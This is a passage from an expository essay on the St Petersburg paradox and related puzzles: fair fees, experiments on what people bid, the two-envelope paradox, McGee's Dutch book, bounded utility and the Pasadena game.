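The fee rises very slowly after that. It reaches 20 dollars at about a million games and 24 at about 17 million. Buffon reckoned that this many tosses would take 56 years at six hours a day. For a single game the formula gives a fee of zero, although the ticket is certain to pay at least 2 dollars. Feller's theorem therefore offers no help to Lin, who wants to buy one ticket. (The philosopher Kenny Easwaran later built a rule for games without an expected value on the same long-run idea.)

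A seller would not think the fee fair either. Csörgő and Simons (1993), in *On Steinhaus' Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, calculated how often the seller at least breaks even. They compared Feller's fee with a scheme that the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus published in 1949. Steinhaus varied the fee from game to game, in the order 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16 and so on. Half of the fees are 2 dollars, a quarter are 4 and an eighth are 8, so in the long run the player pays each amount as often as the game pays it out.

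| Games played | Feller's fee per game | Seller at least breaks even | Steinhaus's average fee per game | Seller at least breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 0% | $2 | 50% |
| 2 | $1 | 0% | $3 | 50% |
| 4 | $2 | 6% | $4 | 47% |
| 8 | $3 | 13% | $5 | 46% |
| 16 | $4 | 16% | $6 | 45% |
| 32 | $5 | 18% | $7 | 45% |

Under Feller's fee, the seller's chance of coming out ahead levels off at about 21 per cent, so the player comes out ahead nearly four times in five. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the ratio of total winnings to total fee. That ratio approaches 1, but very slowly. For large *n*, the total winnings have an even chance of exceeding *n* log₂ *n* by at least about 2.6 dollars per game, which is 26 per cent of Feller's fee for 1,024 games and still 13 per cent for a million.

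Charging log₂ *n* + 2.6 dollars a game for *n* games would give each side an even chance of coming out ahead, but Csörgő and Simons doubt that a seller would accept that price. Every game pays at least 2 dollars, so the seller can make at most the fees minus 2 dollars a game, while the player's winnings have no limit.

### Buffon's child and the computers

Buffon had a child play 2,048 games. No game lasted more than nine tosses, and the average payout, doubled to match the prizes used here, was 9.80 dollars. Buffon's counting method predicted 11, and he settled on a fair fee of about 10.

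Later repetitions gave larger averages. Neugebauer reports that three correspondents of the mathematician Augustus De Morgan repeated the trial by hand and Jacques Dutka ran it eleven times on a computer. Together, the fourteen runs averaged 14.60 dollars a game. In 1981 David Tolman and James Foster simulated 1,000 such experiments of 2,048 games each. The median of the 1,000 averages was 13.60 dollars a game, exactly what log₂ *n* + 2.6 gives for 2,048 games. The average over all the experiments was higher, at 19.60 dollars, as expected, because together they amount to about two million games, for which Feller's fee is 21 dollars.

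Running a simulation for longer doesn't bring it closer to a true average. Allan Cesar varied the number of games from 100 to 20,000 and found that the average payout rose with the number played. Any fair price taken from a simulation therefore depends on when the person running it chose to stop.

The psychologist Lola Lopes simulated selling the game in 1981. Each of 100 imaginary businesses sold it to up to a million buyers and closed if it fell more than 10,000 dollars into debt. At 25 dollars a ticket, which is above Feller's fee for a million games, only 19 businesses survived. At 100 dollars, 90 survived, with an average gain of nearly 56 million dollars. A business that would have made money over the full million sales can fail if it has to pay a large prize early.

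### Two players who share their winnings

In *Pooling strategies for St Petersburg gamblers*, Csörgő and Simons show that two people who each hold a St Petersburg ticket both gain by agreeing to split their total winnings. Normally, such an agreement would be expected to reduce their risk but leave their expected winnings unchanged.

Compared with keeping a single ticket, sharing raises the chance of getting at least 3 dollars from 1/2 to 3/4, and the chance of at least 5 dollars from 1/4 to 7/16. Sharing never lowers the chance of reaching any amount, though for some amounts, such as 4 or 8 dollars, it makes no difference. Statisticians call this relation stochastic dominance. It compares the chances of reaching each amount, whereas the dominance that Lin uses compares payouts flip by flip.

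The reason is that the sum of two tickets has the same distribution as twice the first ticket, plus the second ticket whenever the second pays no more than the first. This added payment is the players' gain. If the second ticket pays 2^k dollars, the chance that the first pays at least as much is 2/2^k, so the gain averages 2^k × 2/2^k = 2 dollars, whatever *k* is, or one dollar for each player.

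The two players together still receive what the two tickets pay. If a ticket has a finite price *v*, two half-tickets should also be worth *v*, but by this comparison they are worth *v* + 1. The first flip of tails led to the same impossible equation, *v* = 1 + *v*. This cannot happen in a game with a finite expected value, because the shared and unshared winnings have the same mean, so neither can dominate the other.

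With three players, sharing the winnings equally improves the chance of reaching some amounts but lowers the chance of reaching others. One ticket pays at least 8 dollars 25 per cent of the time, but a third of the winnings from three tickets reaches that amount only 23.8 per cent of the time. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) gives the same counterexample and proves that doubling the number of equal sharers always helps.

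If three players each keep half of their own winnings and give a quarter to each of the others, everyone gains 1.50 dollars. Csörgő and Simons prove that such an agreement yields a definite gain exactly when every share is zero, the whole ticket, or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each player's gain is then the sum of *p* log₂(1/*p*) over the nonzero shares *p*. With 1,024 players and equal shares, each gains 10 dollars, which equals Feller's fee per game for 1,024 games.

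The same arithmetic works against sellers. If two people have each sold a ticket and agree to split what they owe, each becomes more likely to owe a large sum. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) discusses a family of such results for losses with an infinite mean, where spreading the risk can raise the chance of exceeding every threshold. When it does, anyone who prefers smaller losses is better off holding a single risk.

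### What people offer

In 1989, William Bottom and colleagues asked students and also professionals in statistics, economics and management science to write sealed bids for the game in an imaginary auction. The typical bid was close to the median payout, which for one game lies between 2 and 4 dollars.

An experiment with real money has to limit the number of flips, since no laboratory could pay for the longest runs. In February 2007 James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Bodo Vogt offered thirty people nine versions of the game, with limits of one to nine flips. Each cost 25 cents less than its expected value. Participants used their own money, and the experimenters picked one version at random and played it for real. A risk-neutral person would have bought all nine. Most participants did not, and the researchers concluded that the majority were risk averse. Lin's attitude to money is thus uncommon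 even in small, finite gambles.

The biologists Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt used both real and hypothetical stakes. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* they report that limiting the length of the game had little effect on bids, while letting people play repeatedly raised the bid per game considerably. Bids also rose linearly with the smallest prize. These results are consistent with people bidding roughly the median payout, because limiting the game's length hardly changes the median, repeated play raises the median per game, and doubling every prize doubles it.

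Neugebauer tested another idea, from Nicolaus Bernoulli's suggestion that people count small probabilities as zero. In 1732 Nicolaus reasoned that nobody of good sense expects to win 20 coins, so only the prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 coins count and the game is worth 2.5 coins. With the doubled prizes, that becomes 5 dollars.

In one of the studies, researchers asked 361 people in a university canteen in Hanover the most they would pay to play. The prizes were 1, 2, 4 euros and so on, up to a limit that varied by group. The expected values below are calculated from these rules.

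| Largest prize | Expected value | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 |
| €50 | €3.78 | €3 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 |

The offers stopped rising once the largest prize reached 32 euros. In a second study, 232 economics students in Granada bid their own money in an auction where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. The median bid was 1.10 euros when the prize limit was 16 euros, and between 1.50 and 2.00 euros when the limit was 32 to 1,024 euros. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore outcomes with a probability below 1/32.

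The figures fit that explanation, but they fit others too. A person whose utility is the logarithm of the prize alone would pay 1.96 euros for the version with a limit of 32 euros and 2 euros for the version with no limit, and no auction of this size could detect a difference of four cents. In Hanover, people with higher incomes offered more, which also gives some support to Daniel Bernoulli.

Stated offers are also a poor guide to purchases. In the canteen, 99 people named a price of 5 euros or more, but when the researchers offered them the game for 5 euros, only 19 of them bought it. Those who had named 50 or 100 euros turned it down. In an earlier classroom auction, in 2006, the median bid was below the smallest prize, so at least half the students offered less than they were certain to win.

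The low bids in that auction don't show that a guaranteed euro is worth less than a euro. The students may have hoped for a bargain, distrusted the lecturer or misread the rules. The same could be true of someone who bids 3 euros for a longer game, and even a careful, honest bid shows only what the game is worth to the bidder. Lin's problem is instead to find which price agrees with a person's values, and the canteen offers don't settle that. The offers are also hard to reconcile with dominance, since a ticket with a limit of 1,000 euros never pays less than one with a limit of 32 and sometimes pays hundreds of euros more.

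## 1995 to 2004: tickets always worth swapping, and bets that end in certain loss

Lin does not need a fair price for the St Petersburg ticket as long as she only compares it with money, because she prefers the ticket to every sum. But between 1995 and 2004, philosophers described trades that are bad for people who value money as she does. Some of them pay to exchange one ticket for another just like it. Others accept a series of favourable bets and lose money however the coin lands.

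### Two envelopes

The ticket trades grew out of an older puzzle. Someone puts money in two envelopes, twice as much in one as in the other, and hands a player one of them at random. The player may keep it or swap. Suppose the player's envelope holds *x* dollars. The other then holds 2*x* or *x*/2, and if these are equally likely, it is worth ½ × 2*x* + ½ × *x*/2 = 1.25*x* on average, so the player should swap. But the same reasoning would favour the first envelope if the player had started with the second.

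The mistake lies in "equally likely". The player is as likely to hold the larger sum as the smaller, but this need not be true given the particular sum in the player's envelope. Suppose there are four equally likely pairs: 1 and 2 dollars, 2 and 4, 4 and 8, and 8 and 16. A player who swaps after finding 1 dollar gains a dollar, and one who swaps after finding 2, 4 or 8 dollars gains a quarter of that sum on average. A player who swaps after finding 16 dollars is sure to lose 8. Weighted by their probabilities, the gains add up to 1 dollar and so does the loss. In 2000 Clark and Shackel proved in *The Two-envelope Paradox* that gains and losses cancel whenever the sums have an upper limit, and also when they have no limit but an envelope has a finite expected value.

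Broome (1995) showed in *The two-envelope paradox* that the puzzle remains even for someone who starts with definite probabilities for the sums in the envelopes. In his best-known game, the envelopes hold 2^n and 2^(n+1) dollars with probability 2^n/3^(n+1), where *n* can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. The pair of 1 and 2 dollars has a probability of 1/3, the pair of 2 and 4 has 2/9, and each later pair is two thirds as likely as the one before.

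Suppose the player finds 8 dollars. The pair is either 4 and 8, with probability 4/27, or 8 and 16, with probability 8/81. The smaller pair is one and a half times as likely, so the other envelope holds 4 dollars with probability 3/5 and 16 dollars with probability 2/5. It is worth 3/5 × 4 + 2/5 × 16 = 8.80 dollars. The same calculation works for every sum *x* above 1 dollar:

3/5 × *x*/2 + 2/5 × 2*x* = 1.1*x*.

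A player who finds 1 dollar knows the other envelope holds 2. So whatever the player finds, the other envelope is worth more, and it seems the player might as well swap without looking.

An envelope in this game has no finite expected value, as Clark and Shackel's proof requires, but a game can meet that condition without making swapping attractive at every sum. Suppose the smaller sum is 1 dollar with probability 1/2, 2 dollars with probability 1/4, 4 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on, like a St Petersburg ticket with its prizes halved. A player who finds *x* dollars, above 1, then has a 2/3 chance of halving it and a 1/3 chance of doubling it by swapping, so the other envelope is worth exactly *x* on average. Large sums are a little more likely in Broome's game, so there the other envelope is worth more than *x* on average.

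### Gains that depend on how we group them

Before the player looks, the swap has infinitely many possible outcomes, and for each possible gain there is an equally likely loss of the same size. The player has a 1/6 chance of holding 1 dollar with 2 in the other envelope, which adds 1/6 of a dollar to the expected gain, and a 1/6 chance of the reverse, which subtracts the same amount. The pair of 2 and 4 dollars adds and subtracts 2/9 of a dollar, and the pair of 4 and 8 adds and subtracts 8/27. Each amount is a third larger than the one before, so the total depends on how we group them.

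| Grouped by | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sum in the player's envelope | 1/6 + (2/9 − 1/6) + (8/27 − 2/9) + … | Every term is positive |
| The sum in the other envelope | −1/6 + (1/6 − 2/9) + (2/9 − 8/27) + … | Every term is negative |
| The pair | (1/6 − 1/6) + (2/9 − 2/9) + (8/27 − 8/27) + … | Every term is zero |

A player who decides to swap whatever the envelope holds is using the first grouping. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy argued in 1997 that the puzzle is resolved by examining how conditional and unconditional expectations are connected. A conditional expectation is the expected gain given that the player's envelope holds a particular sum, and an unconditional one is the expected gain before the player knows what it holds. In ordinary games, the unconditional gain is the average of the conditional gains, so it is positive if they all are. In Broome's game the unconditional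 gain does not exist, because the series of gains and losses does not converge. Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, reached the same result.

Clark and Shackel were not satisfied with infinity as the explanation. They presented a game, credited to Robert Black, in which the first grouping gives a finite average gain of 7/12 of a dollar, the second gives a loss of 7/12, and the third gives zero. They argued that zero is correct because only the third grouping keeps each outcome together with its mirror image at every stage of the addition, as the symmetry of the set-up requires. If someone instead fills the first envelope and then puts half or double that sum in the second, with the same odds, the set-up is no longer symmetrical. In that case, they say, the player should swap, and the average gain is 7/12.

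Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, objected that Clark and Shackel's proposal goes beyond standard decision theory. On their account, the expected gain from swapping unopened envelopes is undefined, so the theory does not rank swapping against keeping. Symmetry is a good reason to treat the two envelopes alike, but it supports that answer directly, without a special way of adding.

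They also disagreed about what to do after looking. Clark and Shackel held that the player should stay indifferent unless they find 1 dollar, because a policy of looking and then swapping does no better on average than keeping. Meacham and Weisberg answered that a player who has found 8 dollars faces an ordinary choice between 8 dollars and a gamble with two possible outcomes. Clark and Shackel replied, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, that looking does not change what is in the envelopes, so it should not change the verdict.

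Meacham and Weisberg have the stronger argument, at least for someone like Lin, who values every finite gamble at its expected value. If she sees 8 dollars and accepts that the alternative is worth 8.80, she cannot consistently decline to swap. But then she knows in advance that looking will make her want to swap, whatever she sees.

### Two St Petersburg tickets

Chalmers (2002) made the link to the ticket with no price explicit in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*. Someone plays the St Petersburg game twice, with separate coin flips, and puts the winnings from the first game in envelope A and those from the second in envelope B. Suppose Lin opens envelope A and finds 16 dollars. Envelope B is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would give up the 16 dollars and pay another 100 to have it.

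She would make the same trade whatever she found, because every possible payoff is finite. If she had opened B instead, she would have paid to swap it for A. Yet before she opens either envelope, she has no reason to prefer one to the other.

This happens because the ticket has no fair price. If its fair price were 20 dollars, a player who found 32 dollars would keep them and one who found 16 would swap. Lin would swap any amount, because the ticket is worth more to her than anything it can pay. In Chalmers's words, "any specific result will be disappointing". Once she knows the result, it is always in her interest to play again, but that gives her no reason to swap one unplayed game for another.

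Chalmers concluded that we must reject a principle he called unrestricted dominance. It says that if one option would be preferable given each possible value of some unknown quantity, it is preferable overall. This is stronger than the dominance rule in the argument about Lin's price, which compares what two options pay on each run of the coin. On some runs envelope A pays more than envelope B, so that rule says nothing about them. Lin can therefore give up Chalmers's principle, and the ticket still has no fair price. (Russell and Isaacs drew the opposite lesson in 2021 from a story in which Lin pays for a wasted trip to swap tickets: they kept a version of the principle and blamed her preferences.)

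Some versions of the envelope puzzle fail at a different step. In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) traces each paradoxical argument to one of three faults: making a formal mistake, such as using one term in two senses; overlooking that the unit of measurement is itself uncertain; or relying on an invalid decision rule.

### Paying to get the same ticket back

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) turned the envelope problem into a way of losing money. In their lottery, ticket A is worth 1 dollar with probability 1/8, 2 dollars with probability 7/32, 4 dollars with probability 21/128 and so on, with each further probability three quarters of the last. The officials settle A's value and then roll a seven-sided die to settle the value of ticket B. B is worth twice as much as A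 on three faces and half as much on the other four, except that B is always worth 2 dollars if A is worth 1 dollar.

If A is worth *x*, where *x* is more than 1 dollar, B has a 3/7 chance of being worth 2*x* and a 4/7 chance of being worth *x*/2, so its expected value is 8/7 of *x*. A person who owns A and follows the reasoning that Chalmers rejects will therefore pay a cent to exchange it for B. The officials then offer another ticket in exchange for B and a cent. The same odds apply to this ticket's value relative to B's, so the owner accepts again. The new ticket is A, and the owner has paid 2 cents to get it back.

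That owner could escape by rejecting the step from "given any value" to "overall". So the three philosophers also described a game in which nobody needs to take that step:

1. The officials tell the player the value of A. For a cent, the player may have the value of B minus the value of A added to a bank account.
2. The officials erase the player's memory of the value of A and reveal the value of B. For another cent, the player may have the value of A minus the value of B added to the account.

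Both times, the player is offered a finite gamble with a positive expected gain, so paying looks right. But the two additions cancel, so a player who pays both times is certain to lose 2 cents. The game also works with two friends in separate rooms who have agreed to share their winnings, since each learns the value of one ticket and has reason to pay. Promising each other not to pay would make no difference unless something forced them to keep the promise or they cared about keeping it for its own sake.

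Arntzenius and colleagues do not think these players are irrational. In their view, each decision is correct when the player makes it, but the player cannot make a binding commitment beforehand. They accept the strange consequence that a person who may learn the value of either ticket, but not both, can choose which ticket to prefer, since learning the value of one makes the other look better.

### McGee's bets

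The ticket games depend on carefully chosen probabilities. McGee (1999), in *An airtight Dutch book*, needed only a fair coin and unbounded utility. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Someone flips the coin until it lands heads, as in the St Petersburg game, and a bookmaker offers an endless list of bets on when that will happen. These are the first four, in the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, with heads and tails exchanged:

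| Bet | Player loses | Player wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if heads never comes | $3 if the first heads is on flip 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if it is on flip 1 | $9 if it is on flip 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if it is on flip 2 | $21 if it is on flip 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if it is on flip 3 | $45 if it is on flip 4 | $0.0625 |

A bet is void in all other cases. From the second bet on, Lin is half as likely to win as to lose, but a win pays a little more than twice what a loss costs, so every bet has a positive expected value. Lin accepts them all.

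If the first heads comes on flip 1, she wins 3 dollars on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If it comes on flip 2, she wins 9 and loses 10, and if it comes on flip 3, she wins 21 and loses 22. Each win is followed by a loss one dollar larger on the next bet. If the coin lands tails for ever, which has probability zero, she loses a dollar on bet 1. So she loses a dollar overall on every possible run.

After accepting the first ten bets, she wins 3,069 dollars if the first heads comes on flip 10, which has a probability of 1/1,024, and loses 1 dollar if it comes earlier. The eleventh bet replaces that prize with a 1 dollar loss and adds a prize of 6,141 dollars if the first heads comes on flip 11. Each further bet swaps her prize for one that is half as likely and slightly more than twice as large. Once she has accepted them all, no prize is left, and she loses 1 dollar no matter which flip gives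 the first heads.

The same scheme works on anyone with unbounded utility. The bookmaker treats the figures as units of utility and finds prizes worth that much. If the player takes the bets in order, she is never more than one unit down, so the bookmaker needs enormous prizes but no enormous penalties. The scheme would fail if utility had an upper limit, because after finitely many bets the bookmaker would have no prize good enough to offer.

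The expected value of the first *n* bets together is 2 − 1/2^n dollars, which approaches 2 as *n* grows, but the expected value of the whole list is minus 1. Yudkowsky used this gap to reply to McGee in his 2008 blog post *Trust in Bayes*. He argued that if the value of the infinite list isn't the limit of the values of the finite lists, we have no reason to expect the rational decision about the infinite list to be the limit of the decisions about the finite ones. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that choosing by expected value relies on the values of separate bets adding up. They do add up when utility has an upper limit.

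An obvious objection is that nobody could take infinitely many bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, another blog post, quotes McGee's answer. He granted that the example has no practical importance, but thought it would be surprising if people could be rational only because they have finitely many choices.

### When every choice is beaten

Arntzenius and colleagues defended unbounded utility with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. God will expel her from the Garden only if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

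Satan advises her to consider one piece at a time. If she is going to take finitely many of the other pieces, adding piece 1 gets her more apple without getting her expelled. If she is going to take infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, and she may as well have the extra piece. So she should take piece 1, and by the same reasoning she should take every piece.

Reason doesn't require Eve to take every piece, since she would do better to take none. When a person chooses from finitely many plans, one is at least as good as all the others, and that plan must include any part that would improve every plan lacking it. Eve has infinitely many plans and none is best, because she can always improve a plan to take finitely many pieces by adding another. So although taking piece 1 is better whatever else she does, it doesn't follow that she must choose a plan that includes it.

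The same holds for McGee's bets if Lin has to decide on all of them at once. Accepting the first ten is better than accepting none, and accepting the first eleven is better still, but accepting all of them is worse than accepting none. Some selections, such as all the odd-numbered bets, have no expected value. Whatever strategy she chooses, another is better, so choosing a strategy with a better alternative need not be irrational.

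If she has to decide on the bets one at a time, cannot commit to stopping, and her choice now has no influence on later ones, she has good reason to accept each bet and will lose a dollar. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this and compare her to a line of advisers who each decide about one piece of Eve's apple. Each adviser is right to tell Eve to take the piece, but together they get her expelled from Eden.

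Eve's story weakens McGee's case for bounded utility. It involves only one apple, so her utility can be bounded, yet the reasoning still ruins her. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe a similar trap without coin flips. A person repeatedly chooses between taking one dollar bill and taking a larger number, 4 the first time and 8 the second, but then handing back their lowest-numbered bill to be destroyed. Taking the larger number always gives a bigger profit in that round. But after infinitely many rounds, someone who always does so has handed back every bill, while someone who took one bill each time has kept them all.

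McGee's bets can be spread over many people with bounded utility. Bet 2 splits into four small bets, each risking 1 dollar to win 2.25, and the later bets split in the same way. If a different person takes each small bet, everyone has made a good bet and nobody risks more than a dollar, yet the bookmaker is certain to collect a dollar overall.

### A cheque for any sum

Yudkowsky reduced McGee's problem to a simpler offer. Suppose someone will write Lin a cheque for any finite sum she names. Whatever sum she names, naming one dollar more would be better. She therefore has no best choice, but if she refuses to choose, she gets nothing.

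Having no best choice is a different problem from having no fair price. A cheque for 500 dollars is worth exactly 500 dollars to Lin, and every other cheque she could ask for has an exact fair price too. She has no best choice because there is no largest cheque. If a seller instead offers her either 100 dollars or a St Petersburg ticket, her best choice is the ticket, even though it has no fair price.

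A person who gives *x* dollars a utility of 1 − 1/*x* has a fair price for the St Petersburg ticket because their utility has a ceiling. They still have no best sum to write on the cheque, since more money is always better, but they can come close to the ceiling by naming a very large sum. A million dollars brings them within a millionth of it. Lin has no ceiling to approach. Arntzenius and colleagues, who discuss the same choice with years of life in place of dollars, say that for someone like her we can only rank the answers, so that asking for two years is better than asking for one.

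Waiting can produce the same problem even when utility is bounded. Yudkowsky imagines a person whose utility can never exceed 1 and who can take 0.5 today, 0.75 tomorrow, 0.875 the day after, and so on. Waiting one more day is always better, but someone who always waits gets nothing.

So Lin can excuse choosing a beaten cheque because all the others are beaten too. Russell and Isaacs accept that excuse for McGee's bets but not for swapping tickets. In the two-ticket game, a player can plan to pay only on hearing that a ticket is worth 1 dollar, and no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. A player who pays both times loses 2 cents for certain, although this better plan was available from the start.

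### A chocolate bar and a very long life

Banning unbounded utility would stop McGee's bookmaker and give every ticket a price, but Arntzenius and colleagues call such bans a "craven line of retreat", to be used only as a last resort.

If utility has a ceiling, a chocolate bar can be worth more than another thousand happy years of life. Suppose the bar is worth one unit of utility, and no life, however long and happy, is worth more than a million units. Then at most a million successive blocks of a thousand happy years can each add a whole unit. If each block adds less than the one before, then after a billion years another thousand happy years is worth less than the chocolate. Raising the ceiling only delays this.

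A defender of the ceiling can answer that the bar loses value too, since someone with a billion happy years ahead may be so close to the ceiling that no treat adds a whole unit. Arntzenius and colleagues avoid this reply with an example that compares everything from the same starting point. Their Methuselah says that, for any probability above zero, he would prefer that chance of living extra years to a guaranteed dollar if there were enough of them.

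Suppose the dollar is worth one unit of utility to him. If he prefers a one-in-a-thousand chance of some extension to the dollar, that extension is worth more than 1,000 units, and if he prefers a one-in-a-million chance of some extension, that one is worth more than a million. For every probability, however small, there is some extension for which he would prefer the chance to the dollar, so his utility has no ceiling. If it had a ceiling of a million units, any chance below one in a million would be worth less than the dollar to him, whether the extension was a century or a trillion years. His preferences seem perfectly coherent to Arntzenius and colleagues, who want a decision theory that allows them.

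Some people do not share Methuselah's preferences. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes trying to imagine better and better worlds and finding that the improvements level off, as they would if utility had a ceiling. One reader objects that a ceiling low enough to affect real decisions looks like a failure to notice differences of scale, while one high enough to avoid this problem makes no practical difference. The objection is compatible with people's values having a very high ceiling, but it removes much of the practical reason for wanting one.

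The Methuselah case and the levelling-off each concern a few comparisons at a time, so neither settles whether unbounded preferences are reasonable as a whole. Methuselah's preferences are enough to recreate the original puzzle. By Menger's construction, a coin game whose prizes were long enough extensions of his life would be worth more to him than any one of those extensions, and he could not name a fair price for it in years or in dollars, just as Lin cannot for her ticket.

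## 2004 to 2016: games with no expected value, and rules for ranking them

Lin cannot put a price on a St Petersburg ticket, but she may still have to choose between two tickets, and some of those choices look easy. If one ticket pays a dollar more than the other on every run of the coin, it must be better. Expected value cannot rank the two, because it is infinite for both. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) introduced a harder case, a game whose expected value is neither finite nor infinite. Over the next twelve years, philosophers proposed several rules for ranking such games without first pricing them.

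### The Pasadena game

The Pasadena game uses the same coin flips as the St Petersburg game. If the first heads comes on flip *n* and *n* is odd, the player receives 2^n/*n* dollars. If *n* is even, the player pays 2^n/*n* dollars, so the player loses money one time in three.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Player's payoff | Adds to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
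| 3 | 1/8 | $2.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $6.40 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −$10.67 | −1/6 |

In the order of the flips, the last column adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, which is about 0.69. So 69 cents looks like the fair price. But take the same series, and below it a copy in which every term is half as large:

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + … = ln 2

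1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2

Now add the two lines. The 1/2 cancels the −1/2, the two terms of −1/4 make −1/2, the 1/6 cancels the −1/6, and the two terms of −1/8 make −1/4. What remains is

1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … = 1.5 ln 2,

or about 1.04. This line contains every contribution from the game exactly once, with two gains before each loss. The game has not changed, but the price has gone up by half. An order with four losses after each gain brings the total to exactly zero.

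Any other total is possible too. The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, eventually exceed any number, and so do the losses in size. To reach 100, we can add gains until the total passes 100, then one loss, then gains until it passes 100 again, and so on. This uses every gain and every loss, and because the terms shrink towards zero, the total settles at 100. In the St Petersburg game, all the contributions are positive, so their sum is infinite in any order.

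Nover and Hájek imagined writing the payoffs on a stack of cards, one for each possible length of the game. Dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order doesn't change the game, but adding up each card's contribution to the expected value in the new order may give a different total. Nover and Hájek rejected the reply that the order of the flips is the natural one to use. An example that supports them is a wheel of fortune with sectors covering 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its rim, which offers the same payoffs at the same odds in a single spin, with no first or second flip.

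The problem also affects ordinary choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example that Hájek and Michael Smithson published in 2012, about a person choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If this person thinks there is any chance, however tiny, that the pizza will lead to a round of the Pasadena game, the pizza has no expected value either, so expected value cannot rank the two dinners.

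### A dollar more on every run

Nover and Hájek also described the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game no matter which flip first lands heads. The Altadena game is plainly better, but expected value cannot rank the two because neither has one. Hájek and Nover report that Terrence Fine's result about the St Petersburg game also covers these games. A person can assign any finite values to the three games without violating the standard axioms, and can even value the Pasadena game above the other two.

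Dominance ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, and Mark Colyvan argued in 2006 that decision theory should rely on dominance where expected value fails. But dominance can't rank one game above another if it pays less in even one outcome. In *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008), Colyvan introduced the Petrograd game, which pays a dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands (3 dollars, 5, 9, 17 and so on). Suppose we alter it to pay a dollar less than the St Petersburg game if the first heads comes on flip 100. The altered game no longer dominates, although the player would do worse with it only once in about 10^30 plays.

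Colyvan's rule works with the differences between two games. For each way the coin could fall, subtract one game's payoff from the other's, multiply the difference by its probability, and add up the results:

relative expectation of A over B = *p*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *p*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + *p*₃(*a*₃ − *b*₃) + …

If the total is positive, A is better. For Petrograd over St Petersburg every difference is one dollar, so the total is 1. For Altadena over Pasadena it is also 1. The altered Petrograd game comes out ahead by 1 − 1/2^99, just short of a dollar. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 1 − 1/2^100, which allows for only half of the change.)

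By Colyvan's rule, a Petrograd ticket is worth exactly one dollar more to Lin than a St Petersburg ticket, although she cannot price either in dollars alone. The rule also supports her view that every finite price is too low, since the relative expectation of a St Petersburg ticket over any fixed sum is infinite. It is compatible with Russell and Isaacs's conclusion that no number measures what the ticket is worth to her, because it compares games in pairs without assigning a number to any single game.

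The rule cannot rank the two games if they use different coins. Suppose the Petrograd game uses a silver coin and the St Petersburg game a copper one. Half of the time the copper coin lands heads on the first toss and pays 2 dollars, while the silver coin's payoff still has an infinite expected value, so the positive differences add up to infinity. The negative differences do too, for the same reason with the coins exchanged, which leaves a total of infinity minus infinity. The rule also cannot rank two ordinary St Petersburg tickets as equal if they use different coins.

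Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, accepted that relative expectation does not solve every problem of this kind. According to Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory*, one remedy they suggested was to pair outcomes that have the same probability. For example, a silver coin that first lands heads on flip 3 would be matched with a copper coin that does the same. Meacham objects that the pairing fails if one coin is very slightly bent, because no two outcomes then have the same probability, even though such a small difference in the odds should hardly matter to the choice.

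Some other cases are out of the rule's reach as well:

- **The Pasadena game against not playing.** Every difference is just the Pasadena payoff, so the total again depends on the order.
- **Tickets as prizes.** Martin Peterson compared a game that adds a St Petersburg ticket to the prize on flip 2 with one that adds it on flip 3. The first is better, since its bonus is twice as likely, but the comparison is once more infinity minus infinity.
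- **Choices that change the odds.** Meacham imagines a choice between betting 2 dollars and betting 1 dollar, at even odds, that a friend's coin will land tails. If the friend learns of the bigger bet, he will kindly use a coin that lands tails two times in three. Ordinary expected value favours the bigger bet, by 67 cents to nothing. Colyvan's rule needs one probability for tails, and here there are two.

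### What repeated play pays on average

Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) bases a game's value on its average winnings over many plays. Feller had shown that in the St Petersburg game this average grows without limit as the number of plays grows. In the Pasadena game it does not, because gains and losses largely offset each other. In Easwaran's definition, a game has a weak expectation *v* if, for any margin, however small, the chance that the average over *n* plays differs from *v* by more than that margin shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Easwaran proposes that a single play is worth *v*.

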